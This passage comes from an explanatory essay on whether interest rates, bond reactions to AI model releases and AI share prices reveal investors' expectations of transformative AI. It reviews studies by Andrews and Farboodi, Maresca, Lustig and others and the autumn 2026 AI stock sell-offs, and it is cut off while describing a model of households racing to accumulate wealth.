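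One week is weak evidence, especially when it included an election that could also have changed investors' views of future deficits. Rates had behaved differently a few weeks earlier. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields reached a 24-year high at the start of October, then tumbled later that month as AI shares fell. This fall is consistent with the AI explanation, but frightened investors often move from shares into government bonds, which lowers yields regardless of what had raised them.

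Yields rose again in November because traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates to fight inflation. Within a week, the odds they gave to two increases by the end of January rose from 11 percent to nearly 70 percent. Such increases affect yields on long bonds much less than yields on short ones. Keeping short-term real rates 1 percentage point higher for three years would add about 0.3 points to a 10-year yield but only 0.1 to a 30-year yield.

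Ordinary growth could explain more than the prospect of transformative AI. With logarithmic utility, an extra half a point of growth every year adds half a point to the 30-year yield, and a 10 percent chance of transformative AI would add less. Matthew Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a higher starting point. Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, which could allow lower rates.

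Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tried to separate these causes. They estimated the real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, which has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, a rise they call a puzzle. They then added up how much this rate changed in the three days around each piece of news about deficits, AI, or monetary policy. Deficit news accounted for about 20 percent of the rise, which they consider a generous estimate. Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it, and the rate fell around AI news.

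The study's data end in 2025, before most of this year's surge in AI companies' bond sales, and investors may absorb some news too gradually for a three-day window to capture. Still, the study counts against Brooks's confidence that deficits explain the rise, and against the idea that investors are coming to expect transformative AI. If economists can't explain a 1-point rise, they can't subtract the ordinary causes and attribute the rest to AI.

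### What someone who disagrees with investors could do

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect what people know, because anyone who knows better can trade on it until the price is right. On that view, someone who expects transformative AI soon should treat low real rates as a reason for doubt. Chow and colleagues take this argument seriously, though they describe interest rates as only one of several ways to forecast AI. They estimate that if investors are wrong, people could make at least $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds.

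Suppose investors ignore transformative AI and price the 30-year bond at $41, but one person is sure that its true chance is 25 percent. The bond is worth only $30.50 to that person, who can borrow at the low rate and spend the money, or bet that the rate will rise.

Borrowing makes sense only if the interest rate is low and repayment is due late. Governments can borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 3 percent, but households usually pay more. With the preferences in the example, someone who pays 1 percentage point more than the government gains from borrowing only if the chance of transformative AI is above 26 percent. At 3 points more, the chance must be above 59 percent. Most loans also require monthly payments from the start, so the borrower repays much of the money before transformative AI arrives. Banks also limit how much they lend against a salary.

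To bet against a bond, a trader borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. If the 30-year real yield rises from 3 to 5 percent, the price falls by 44 percent. But if the yield first drops to 2 percent, the price rises by a third, and the lender may demand more collateral than the trader has. The trader also has to pay the lender the interest the bond would have earned in the meantime.

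The bet also has to pay out while people are alive and money is still useful to them, so a trader can profit only if other investors change their minds and rates rise some time before the transition. A trader who believes that AI will transform the economy in 2035 also has to believe that other investors will realise this by, say, 2031. Someone who expects the transition to take those investors by surprise has no reason to make the bet, however confident they are about AI.

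This weakens the case for deferring to the market. In most markets, people who know better profit when events prove them right, and their trading corrects the price. Here the event makes the profit worthless, so well-informed people will often just spend more, and one household's spending has no noticeable effect on interest rates. The people most likely to hold such beliefs also have too little money to move the market. The nearly $250 billion in shares and options that Anthropic's employees held at its listing is less than 1 percent of the $32 trillion market in American government debt.

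Someone who read the original argument in January 2023 and bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds would nevertheless have made a good profit so far. A 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at the end lost more than a quarter of its value, after inflation, between the end of 2022 and August 2026. That doesn't show that they were right about AI, because deficits or data centres could have caused the same fall.

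Someone who expects transformative AI but can't make large bets can still adjust in small ways, such as choosing a long fixed-rate mortgage over a short one or holding fewer long-term bonds. These choices suit people who expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them. Someone who is more afraid of losing their wages might buy long-term bonds instead. At a real yield of 3 percent, $10,000 grows to about $24,000 in today's purchasing power over 30 years, provided the government still honours its debts.

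## How bond yields react to new AI models

Interest rates depend on deficits, central banks and many other things besides AI. Economists can partly separate out AI's effect by watching how yields change when investors learn something new about it. If investors expect transformative AI to make them rich or kill them, long-term yields should rise when a model release brings it closer. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this reaction and found that yields fell instead.

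### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. Andrews and Farboodi chose US government bonds because their payments don't depend on AI companies' profits. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release, about six weeks, to 30 trading days after it. They included the days before the release because outsiders often try a model before the public does. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, had GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

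Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still down six weeks after a model's release. Most of the fall started 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole reason.

Some releases disappoint people, so the study used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to tell good news from bad. One question there asks when the first general AI system will arrive, and its criteria include robotic skills and a demanding version of the Turing test. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only when the forecast moved earlier. For inflation-linked bonds in particular, larger moves towards an earlier date tended to go with larger falls in yields.

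### Whether the falls could be chance

Long-term yields often move by 0.1 points for reasons unrelated to AI. To see how easily chance could produce the same pattern, Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test:

1. Measure how yields changed around the real release dates.
2. Pick the same number of dates at random within each calendar year, and measure how yields changed around those.
3. Repeat the second step 5,000 times.
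4. Count how often the random dates produce a change as extreme as the real one.

This test assumes that companies choose release dates roughly at random. But one company's release might prompt a rival to release sooner, so a second test keeps the real dates and shifts the entire yield history backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table shows the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

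| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 98% | 74% |
| Forecast moved later | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

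The evidence is stronger for the shorter period. One likely reason is that companies released so many models in 2025 that every trading day that year fell within 30 trading days of a release, which left few ordinary days for comparison. But testing two periods also gives two chances to find a result by luck. Doubling the smaller probability corrects for this, and gives 1.4 percent for the encouraging releases with random dates and 6 percent with shifted yields.

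A few unusual events could also have produced the result. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4 and the first Claude came out in March 2023. When Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, yields still fell around the encouraging releases, though leaving out some combinations made the result statistically insignificant. They also controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, and the falls in long-term yields remained significant. They got similar results when they drew the comparison dates only from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or government bond auctions. Adding releases by Meta and DeepSeek weakened the evidence without changing its direction.

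The asset manager PIMCO ran a simpler check on 43 model release days since January 2023, using the real rate that investors expect for a five-year period starting five years ahead. That rate rose by about 1 percentage point over the whole period but fell by about 1 point in total on the release days. If the rate typically moves by 0.06 points a day, chance alone would typically move it by about 0.4 points over 43 days, so a full point is unusual. But many of the dates are the same as in the main study, so this is not independent confirmation. PIMCO also sells bond funds, so it may have an interest in the result.

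Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that yields fall around encouraging releases. It still rests on 17 events in three years.

### Why bad news doesn't raise yields

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Yet yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that pushed the Metaculus forecast later. This is odd, because investors should by now expect any fall that releases reliably bring and buy bonds in advance.

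Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news counted as bad only on one narrow forecasting question. Metaculus also has a forecast of whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. Around the 13 supposedly bad releases, that probability rose three times and fell once, for an average gain of 0.5 points. Around the 17 good ones, it rose seven times and fell once, for an average gain of 1.3 points. On this measure, investors received good news of varying strength and almost no bad news.

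That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The probability had already passed 95 percent by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so nearly all of the difference comes from the earliest releases. The explanation also doesn't show why investors kept underestimating progress for three years.

### What the simplest model implies

Andrews and Farboodi applied a formula like the one in the previous section to interest rates on loans that start ten years in the future, by which time AI might have changed the economy. The average release of a new AI model lowered these rates by about 0.098 percentage points.

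If lower expected growth caused the whole 0.098-point fall, and θ is 2, investors cut their growth forecast by half that amount, or 0.049 points a year. If growth expectations didn't change, investors lowered their yearly probability of extinction, or of riches so great that bond payments stop mattering, by a combined 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall, because it would have lowered rates on the most distant lending more than other rates, and those distant rates didn't fall by more.

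These amounts are small for one release, but over all 30 they add up to a cut of 1.47 points in expected growth, or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. The second figure is very hard to believe. Long-term real yields were only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, so investors can hardly have been demanding an extra 2.93 points for the risk of extinction or limitless wealth. Other AI news might have kept raising their estimate of that probability between releases, but that would leave unexplained why model releases lowered it.

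Extreme outcomes can't fully explain how bonds reacted to the model releases, because ordinary and inflation-linked bonds reacted differently. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a lower chance of it should raise both prices by the same percentage. But around the releases, ordinary bonds that mature in nine years or more rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones. The difference is only marginally significant at nine years but becomes clearer for longer bonds.

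The remaining explanation is lower expected growth, which is a strange response to better AI. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the reason might be disruption to the labour market. But the economic model treats the whole country as one household, so it can't represent an economy that grows while many of its workers get poorer.

### If shareholders gain and bond buyers don't

The economist Caleb Maresca drops the assumption of a single household. The people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the ones who gain from AI. If they own few shares and expect their wages to fall, good news about AI makes them want to save more, so they will accept a lower return.

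An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose shareholders and workers each do half of the country's spending, impatience is 1 percent, and utility is logarithmic, so the safe rate equals impatience plus the growth rate of bond buyers' spending. At first everyone's spending grows by 2 percent a year, and the safe rate is 3 percent. Then AI makes shareholders' spending grow by 23 percent a year while workers' spending shrinks by 1 percent. Total spending now grows by 11 percent, and a model with one household would predict a safe rate of 12 percent. But if only workers buy safe bonds, the rate is zero.

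In Maresca's own model, mentioned earlier, the safe rate falls nearly to zero despite rapid growth. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

The weak point is how the shareholders behave. People who expect to be much richer, and who can earn over 20 percentage points more on shares than they pay on loans, have a strong reason to borrow from workers, which would push the safe rate back up. The result therefore depends on something that limits this borrowing, such as the risk of the shares or restrictions on credit. In Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, competition for capital raised one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent. The difference between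 the two models' results shows how much they depend on their assumptions.

If this explanation is right, households with few shares should save more and become more pessimistic about their pay after encouraging AI news, which surveys could test. Share prices should also rise as yields fall, but Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around either group of releases. This is some evidence against Maresca's explanation, though share prices are noisy. Andrews and Farboodi also describe a related account by the economist Ricardo Caballero, in which rich households save most of their gains from AI and so lower interest rates without anyone becoming poorer.

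### If growth makes government debt safer

All of this assumes that US government bonds are safe. Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argues that AI could lower yields by making them safer:

1. Investors in government debt ultimately rely on future budget surpluses, before interest, to repay them.
2. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises at least as fast, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets.
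3. Government spending rises much less. The cost of Medicare, for instance, depends mainly on how many people turn 65.
4. Faster growth therefore improves the budget and makes the debt worth more.
5. So good news about AI should raise bond prices, which lowers yields.

The second and third steps have solid support. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. With half a percentage point of extra growth, debt would reach about 124 percent of GDP by 2055 instead of 172 percent.

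The effect on yields is much less certain. They estimate that 0.1 points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion, or 4 percent, to the value of debt now worth about $32 trillion. Their article equates this gain with a fall in yields of about 0.7 points in one passage and 1.01 points in another. The first figure implies that the average payment on the debt is about six years away, and the second implies about four years. The article also gives two figures, 1.07 percent and 1.53 percent, for how much revenue grows when GDP grows by 1 percent. In *The silent wager*, a report for the German development bank KfW, Bales (2026) uses the higher figure but assumes that yields fall by only 0.3 points, and describes even that as highly optimistic.

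Even the smaller response would make the bond market's reaction easier to believe. The 10-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 percentage points around 17 releases in an earlier version of the main study. On these estimates, investors would have to raise their growth forecasts by only 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points per release to explain that fall. The one-household model would require a larger revision in the wrong direction, with investors lowering their forecasts.

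Other prices fit less well with the idea that investors thought a US default had become less likely. Insurance against a default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of five-year insurance. Corporate bond yields also fell, even though companies don't collect taxes. If the government alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened around the encouraging releases, but it didn't. Companies might have become safer at the same time, which would hide the effect.

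Lustig, Kung and Paron expect more than a third of any fall in yields to come from lower inflation expectations. Lower inflation expectations can't explain why inflation-linked yields fell. They attribute most of the rest to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors demand for committing money for many years. PIMCO estimates that a smaller term premium accounts for about half the fall in long-term yields around model releases. But frightened workers who want a safe long-term investment could also reduce the term premium.

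The budget might also improve less than these estimates suggest. Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve find in a working paper that AI could cut American deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of the saving (reported in Bove 2026). Congress could also spend the gains on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. Higher tax brackets bring in more money only if incomes rise broadly. If wages collapsed, the government would lose income tax revenue and have more people to support. The fiscal explanation is therefore more plausible for moderate growth than for the transition that most worries savers.

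### If people save for things that don't exist yet

The economics writer Nicholas Decker made the earlier objection that the incentive to save depends on what growth provides. In a passage published by Marginal Revolution, he points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them, as it did with televisions. If goods improve and prices stay the same, a dollar buys more enjoyment later, so people have a reason to wait to spend it.

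Decker's point about quality holds only for people whose risk aversion is below 1. Suppose everything people buy becomes twice as good and nothing else changes. An extra dollar then buys twice as much quality, but people already have twice as much as before, so they care less about getting more. With logarithmic utility, which means a risk aversion of 1, these two effects cancel exactly. At a risk aversion of 2, the second effect is stronger, and an extra dollar is worth half as much as before.

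New kinds of goods make a stronger case. Suppose a household spends 100 on ten kinds of goods, 10 on each, and its utility from each kind is logarithmic. The table shows what happens when its income doubles.

| Kinds of goods available | Spending on each | Value of an extra dollar (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 1.5 |

If the number of kinds of goods doubles along with income, the household gets richer but values extra money as much as before, so growth gives it no reason to demand a higher interest rate. If the number triples while income doubles, the household will want to save more than before, and rates will fall.

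The evidence from 89 countries described earlier suggests that new goods have only partly offset the effect of growing richer. AI could be different if it produced something people want far more than another gadget. We can't tell from bond prices whether investors have this possibility in mind. Researchers could survey people to find out whether those who expect medical breakthroughs save more than those who expect only cheaper goods.

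### Open and closed models

Nearly all of the 30 releases were of closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated an earlier version of the study with 24 closed and 23 open releases. Relative to their trend, 30-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

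Yields react differently to open and closed models, which helps to separate the explanations. Under both the fiscal account and the argument from new goods, yields should fall after any release that promises growth, whether or not people can download the model. Maresca's account could explain the difference. Closed models may bring most of their profits to a few companies' shareholders, while open ones, which cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than equally capable closed models, could spread the gains to workers and small firms. If bond buyers expect to share in the gains, they have less reason to save.

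Borrowing could also explain this. A company that adopts an open model may borrow to build its own data centre or train its own version. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect AI data centres to need large amounts of long-term finance for years. Their argument implies that good news about AI should raise yields, which may have happened around open releases but not closed ones.

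The evidence is weaker for open releases, because in some of Björkegren's checks the rise in yields around them was hard to tell from the ordinary trend. The fall around closed releases and the gap between the two groups were more robust. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but neither fact explained the gap.

A more serious problem is that Björkegren found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, the division that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi. Both studies could be right, since they use different releases and end at different dates. But with only a few dozen events, researchers who divide them in several ways may find a striking pattern by chance. Companies are releasing new models quickly, and the additional data should settle the question.

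### Whether low rates still imply long timelines

Evidence from model releases makes it less certain that investors who expected transformative AI would demand higher yields. Even a little doubt greatly weakens the argument that low interest rates mean transformative AI is far off.

In the earlier calculation, the 10-year real yield was almost 200 times more likely if investors expected nothing unusual than if they saw an even chance of explosive growth. If there is a 10 percent chance that Maresca is right that such expectations hardly affect yields, that ratio falls to about 10. If the chance is 50 percent, it falls to about 2, and someone with short timelines would then have little reason to revise them because of bond prices.

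Low yields are still good evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon. Maresca's account, the fiscal account and the argument from new goods all concern people who survive to spend their money. Extinction would make a bond worthless to both shareholders and workers, however sound the government's budget. A 10-year real yield below 3 percent is inconsistent with investors expecting an even chance of extinction within a few years. A smaller expected risk could fail to show up in yields, especially if investors also fear a wage collapse.

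The reaction to model releases doesn't prove that investors have short timelines either. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but yields could also fall by 0.1 percentage points because investors expect a slightly healthier government budget or because workers worry about ordinary job losses. Neither group needs to believe that AI will change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

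## What share prices can and cannot reveal

In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, cost about 94 times its yearly dividends (Wachter and Wachter, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, 2026). A share can pay more when a company earns more, while a bond pays a fixed sum however well AI does. High prices for AI shares may therefore be a sign that investors expect transformative AI, but a share's price depends on much more than expected profits.

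Investors can value a share with the same kind of sum as the saver's earlier one:

share price = sum over years and futures of (probability × payout × value of a dollar to the investor then, compared with now)

As before, extinction adds nothing, and a payout counts for more if the investor will be poor when it arrives. When payouts grow steadily, the sum simplifies to:

share price = yearly payout ÷ (required return − growth of payouts)

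The required return rises with the same factors as the interest rate on a safe bond, including impatience, extinction hazard and growth in investors' own spending. Investors usually also want a premium for risk, which the table leaves out. The table assumes logarithmic utility and impatience of 2 percent a year.

| Case | Growth of investors' spending | Growth of payouts | Required return | Price ÷ yearly payout |
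|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 2% | 4% | 50 |
| Everything grows faster | 10% | 10% | 12% | 50 |
| Ordinary growth, 1% yearly extinction risk | 2% | 2% | 5% | 33 |
| Only the company grows faster | 2% | 3% | 4% | 100 |

In the second row, growth is five times as fast but the price is the same, because the investors are also richer and each dollar of the larger payouts matters less to them. If risk aversion were 2 instead of 1, the faster growth would cut the price from 25 times the payout to about 8. In this example, a company's share price rises when the company grows faster than its investors' spending. That can happen because the company does very well or because the investors do badly.

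### AI shares as insurance against AI

*Hedging the Singularity*, by the Federal Reserve Board economist Andrew Chen, works out prices for the second possibility. Its main case assumes the following:

1. Each year there is a small chance of an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by half.
2. The typical household's share of that total halves, so its own spending falls by a quarter.
3. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15 to 32 percent. Their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth.
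4. Risk aversion is 4, so a dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after its loss.
5. The household can buy listed AI shares, but not founders' stakes, private companies or companies that nobody has founded yet.

Economists call the last assumption market incompleteness. Households can't insure themselves fully, so they bid up the listed AI shares, which are the only partial insurance they can buy.

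| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | AI shares (price ÷ dividend) | Other shares (price ÷ dividend) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, and a fifth of breakthroughs cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Most of the increase comes from the household's fear that the breakthrough would reduce its spending. If the breakthrough left spending unchanged, a 1 percent yearly chance of it would raise the ratio for AI shares only to 11.8. If the household shared fully in the gains, so that its spending rose by half, the ratio would be 9.1, slightly lower than with no chance of a breakthrough. Investors who agree about AI and about AI companies' dividends could therefore pay either 9 or 26 times those dividends, depending on what they expect to happen to their own incomes.

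AI shares are also an expensive way for savers to insure against losing their wages. If the chance of a breakthrough is 1 percent a year, AI shares return about 5.8 percent in each year without one, while other shares return about 9.7 percent.

Expected redistribution would make AI shares cheaper. Suppose the household starts with 70 percent of all consumption, and after a breakthrough the government takes 30 percent of AI owners' consumption, wastes 15 percent of the proceeds and gives the household the rest. The household's spending would then rise by about a tenth instead of falling by a quarter. The ratio for AI shares would drop from 26.5 to 10.6, with the companies' dividends unchanged.

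The model shows that fear can raise prices, but not how much it has done so. It fixes the household's loss in advance, however many AI shares the household buys. Its ratios are also far below the market's 94, so only the gap between AI shares and others is informative. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could explain that. An AI system wrote everything in the paper after the preface. Chen says in the preface that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI, is wrong as written, but the model's prices don't depend on it.

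### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies reveal something about their expectations when they spend their own money. Wachter and Wachter use the investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate how much more productive those companies think AI has become:

1. A company invests until the last dollar only just earns its cost. If its equipment becomes twice as productive, it will want twice as much.
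2. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion.
3. They invested $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027 bring the total to about $2,450 billion.
4. That is enough to expand the stock 2.7-fold, to about $1,670 billion, and to replace what wears out.
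5. So the companies must think that AI has made this capital about 2.7 times as productive. If they are wrong, they are losing money.

This gain adds only about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector began as roughly 3 percent of the economy. The study's larger forecasts come from assuming a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
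|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty; they did not infer it from the spending. Investment of a trillion dollars a year is therefore compatible with a boom that falls far short of transformative AI.

For the years after 2030, the paper uses share prices. A price of 94 times dividends means a dividend yield of 1.06 percent. The paper estimates the required return at about 8 percent by adding 5 percentage points for risk to the 30-year real interest rate. Dividends must then grow by about 7 percent a year to make up the difference, which implies a 4 percent chance of another boom each year.

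That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If investors require only 3 percentage points of extra return for risk, the implied growth falls to about 5 percent and the chance of a boom to less than 3 percent. The estimate also relies on the dividend yield, which leaves out the money American companies return to shareholders by buying back shares. Finally, it holds the return investors require fixed, whatever they expect of AI. Elsewhere in the study, Wachter and Wachter let the required return adjust. A claim on all the economy's consumption then costs 49.5 times yearly consumption in every scenario, with or without booms, so a high price in that version is not evidence of growth.

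The spending figures are better evidence, but only of what managers believe. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out that the growth forecasts rely on AI companies having accurate expectations, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that telecommunications companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each AI company might also be investing in the hope of beating the other four, so Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if every company expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain then ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so companies racing for the same market would still need to be optimistic to justify their spending.

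### When a mistaken price builds something lasting

People usually ask whether AI shares are a bubble or a fair reflection of future profits. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes a third possibility, in which investors pay too much and thereby make the economy permanently richer:

1. AI capital does work that people used to do, so as it accumulates, more income goes to the owners of capital.
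2. Owners save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Workers in the model save nothing.
3. The economy can therefore settle in two places. In one, there is little capital and interest rates are high. In the other, there is a lot of capital, and rich owners are content to hold it at a low return.
4. Investors who value capital correctly never move the economy from the first state to the second.
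5. Investors who overestimate the return on AI bid up the price of capital, and companies respond by building more. Interest rates rise during this phase.
6. Investors gradually learn that returns are lower than they thought, and prices fall.
7. If companies have built enough by then, the economy stays in the high-capital state and interest rates end up lower than before the boom. If investors learn too soon, the economy slides back.

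The formula for the interest rate in a settled economy shows how owners' saving lowers it:

interest rate = impatience ÷ (1 + θ × owners' wealth)

Here θ measures how much owners value wealth for its own sake, not their aversion to risk. If impatience is 4 percent and θ times wealth is one third, the rate is 3 percent. If owners' wealth then triples, the rate falls to 2 percent.

In the high-capital state, companies install ordinary equipment alongside AI, which makes workers more productive and raises their wages, although labour's share of income falls. The owners who paid for the boom bear the fall in prices. Someone could therefore be right that AI will transform production and still lose money by buying AI shares near the peak.

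Caballero shows that this could happen but does not show that it is likely. It is harder to achieve when equipment wears out quickly, because the economy has to keep what it built until prices have settled. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, less than a quarter of the original value is left after five years without new investment. Power connections and buildings last longer.

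### Falling shares and famous proofs

Autumn 2026 offers a test of how closely AI share prices follow AI progress. On 6 October, the Nasdaq Composite reached a record and OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Over the following weeks, AI solved more famous problems, while AI shares fell sharply three times.

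The first big fall came on 5 November, after the American midterm elections, when the S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory would delay data centres, and were already worried about expensive borrowing and poor returns on AI spending. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30 percent of the data-centre capacity that American companies were expected to add in 2028.

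Shares soon recovered, and by 11 November the S&P 500 was within 2.6 percent of its record (Associated Press, *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound*, 2026). It then fell for seven trading days in a row. On the last, 20 November, it dropped 3.7 percent and the Nasdaq lost the last of its gains for the year (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). Nvidia fell 14 percent that day, to about 48 percent below its October record (이, *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심*, 2026). This Korean market report lists the same worries about costs, profits and financing, along with monetary policy.

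On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Someone who foresaw this on 6 October and bought Nvidia shares because of it would have lost nearly half their money by the day of its release.

After another recovery, the Nasdaq fell 2.4 percent and Nvidia fell 7.8 percent on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) mentions a report that Nvidia would miss a filing deadline, and senators' questions about where its chips had gone. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target, after a muted response to its latest model. Even so, the Nasdaq closed 7 percent higher than on 20 November.

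The reported causes concern how soon companies can build data centres, the cost of borrowing and who will pay for the output, not what AI will be able to do. The fund manager Ted Parkhill told Reuters there was "no question" that AI would be transformative in the long run, but that this didn't justify the price of every AI share. But journalists can only guess why millions of people sold, and some sellers may well have lowered their forecasts for AI.

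Prices can fall this far without a large change in anyone's beliefs. Suppose investors require a 10 percent return from a company whose payouts they expect to grow by 8 percent a year. Its shares then cost 50 times the yearly payout. If the required return rises to 11 percent and expected growth falls to 7 percent, the shares cost 25 times the yearly payout. Delays also lower prices. At a required return of 15 percent, a share is worth 24 percent less if every future payout arrives two years later.

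The falls show that many investors doubted whether AI companies would earn enough, soon enough, to justify October's prices. OpenAI's flat revenue gives that doubt some support, since a more capable model had not brought in noticeably more money, though two months is a short time to judge. The proofs earn almost nothing directly. Investors might have treated them as a sign of profitable abilities to come, but any effect on prices was too small to outweigh the other news.

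The 10-year Treasury yield fell by 0.14 percentage points on 20 November. This could reflect lower hopes for AI, but it could also reflect investors' usual move from shares to safe bonds.

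## Whether to race for wealth before the transition

Young tech workers in San Francisco sometimes say they are taking a job to "escape the permanent underclass". The journalist Jasmine Sun told Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that the phrase is partly a joke and that most people in Silicon Valley probably don't sincerely believe it. But she often hears people in their twenties use it to explain their choices, because they fear that missing out on a job at Google, Anthropic or OpenAI now could hold them back for good.

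Their fear rests on the argument that people without capital will have no way to rise once AI does their work for less. For this reason, *The permanent underclass* predicts that class hierarchies will stop changing after AGI. People who repeat the slogan conclude that the years before the transition are the last chance to get rich, and that this chance is worth almost any sacrifice.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander traces the slogan to several essays, including *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* and the one by Trammell and Patel. Americans were already using the word "underclass" in the 1980s for people who lived on welfare although they could work, according to City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*. Most of the people who now fear becoming part of a permanent underclass earn high salaries.

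### What happens if everyone races

In 2025, Maresca worked out what would happen if every household followed this reasoning. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* makes these assumptions:

1. All households start with the same wealth and the same beliefs. Each year they divide their income between spending and saving.
2. Each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives.
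3. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and AI replaces all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, so the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI workers.
4. A household's share of the AI workers depends on how much capital it owns at that moment compared with everyone else. The share never changes afterwards.

The rule for dividing up the AI workers is:

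household's share = (its capital ÷ average capital)^λ ÷ average of (capital ÷ average capital)^λ over all households

A household with a share of 1 gets as many AI workers as the average household. λ measures how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. A household with 10 percent more capital than its neighbour gets 10 percent more AI workers if λ is 1, and 46 percent more if λ is 4. Households are competing for labour's share of income, which is 64 percent in the model.

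Maresca took forecasts of the arrival date from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus. In the model, transformative AI requires an unknown number of breakthroughs of unknown difficulty, and any probability that it arrives after more than 60 years counts as probability that it never arrives. The table shows interest rates in the first year after households adopt these forecasts.

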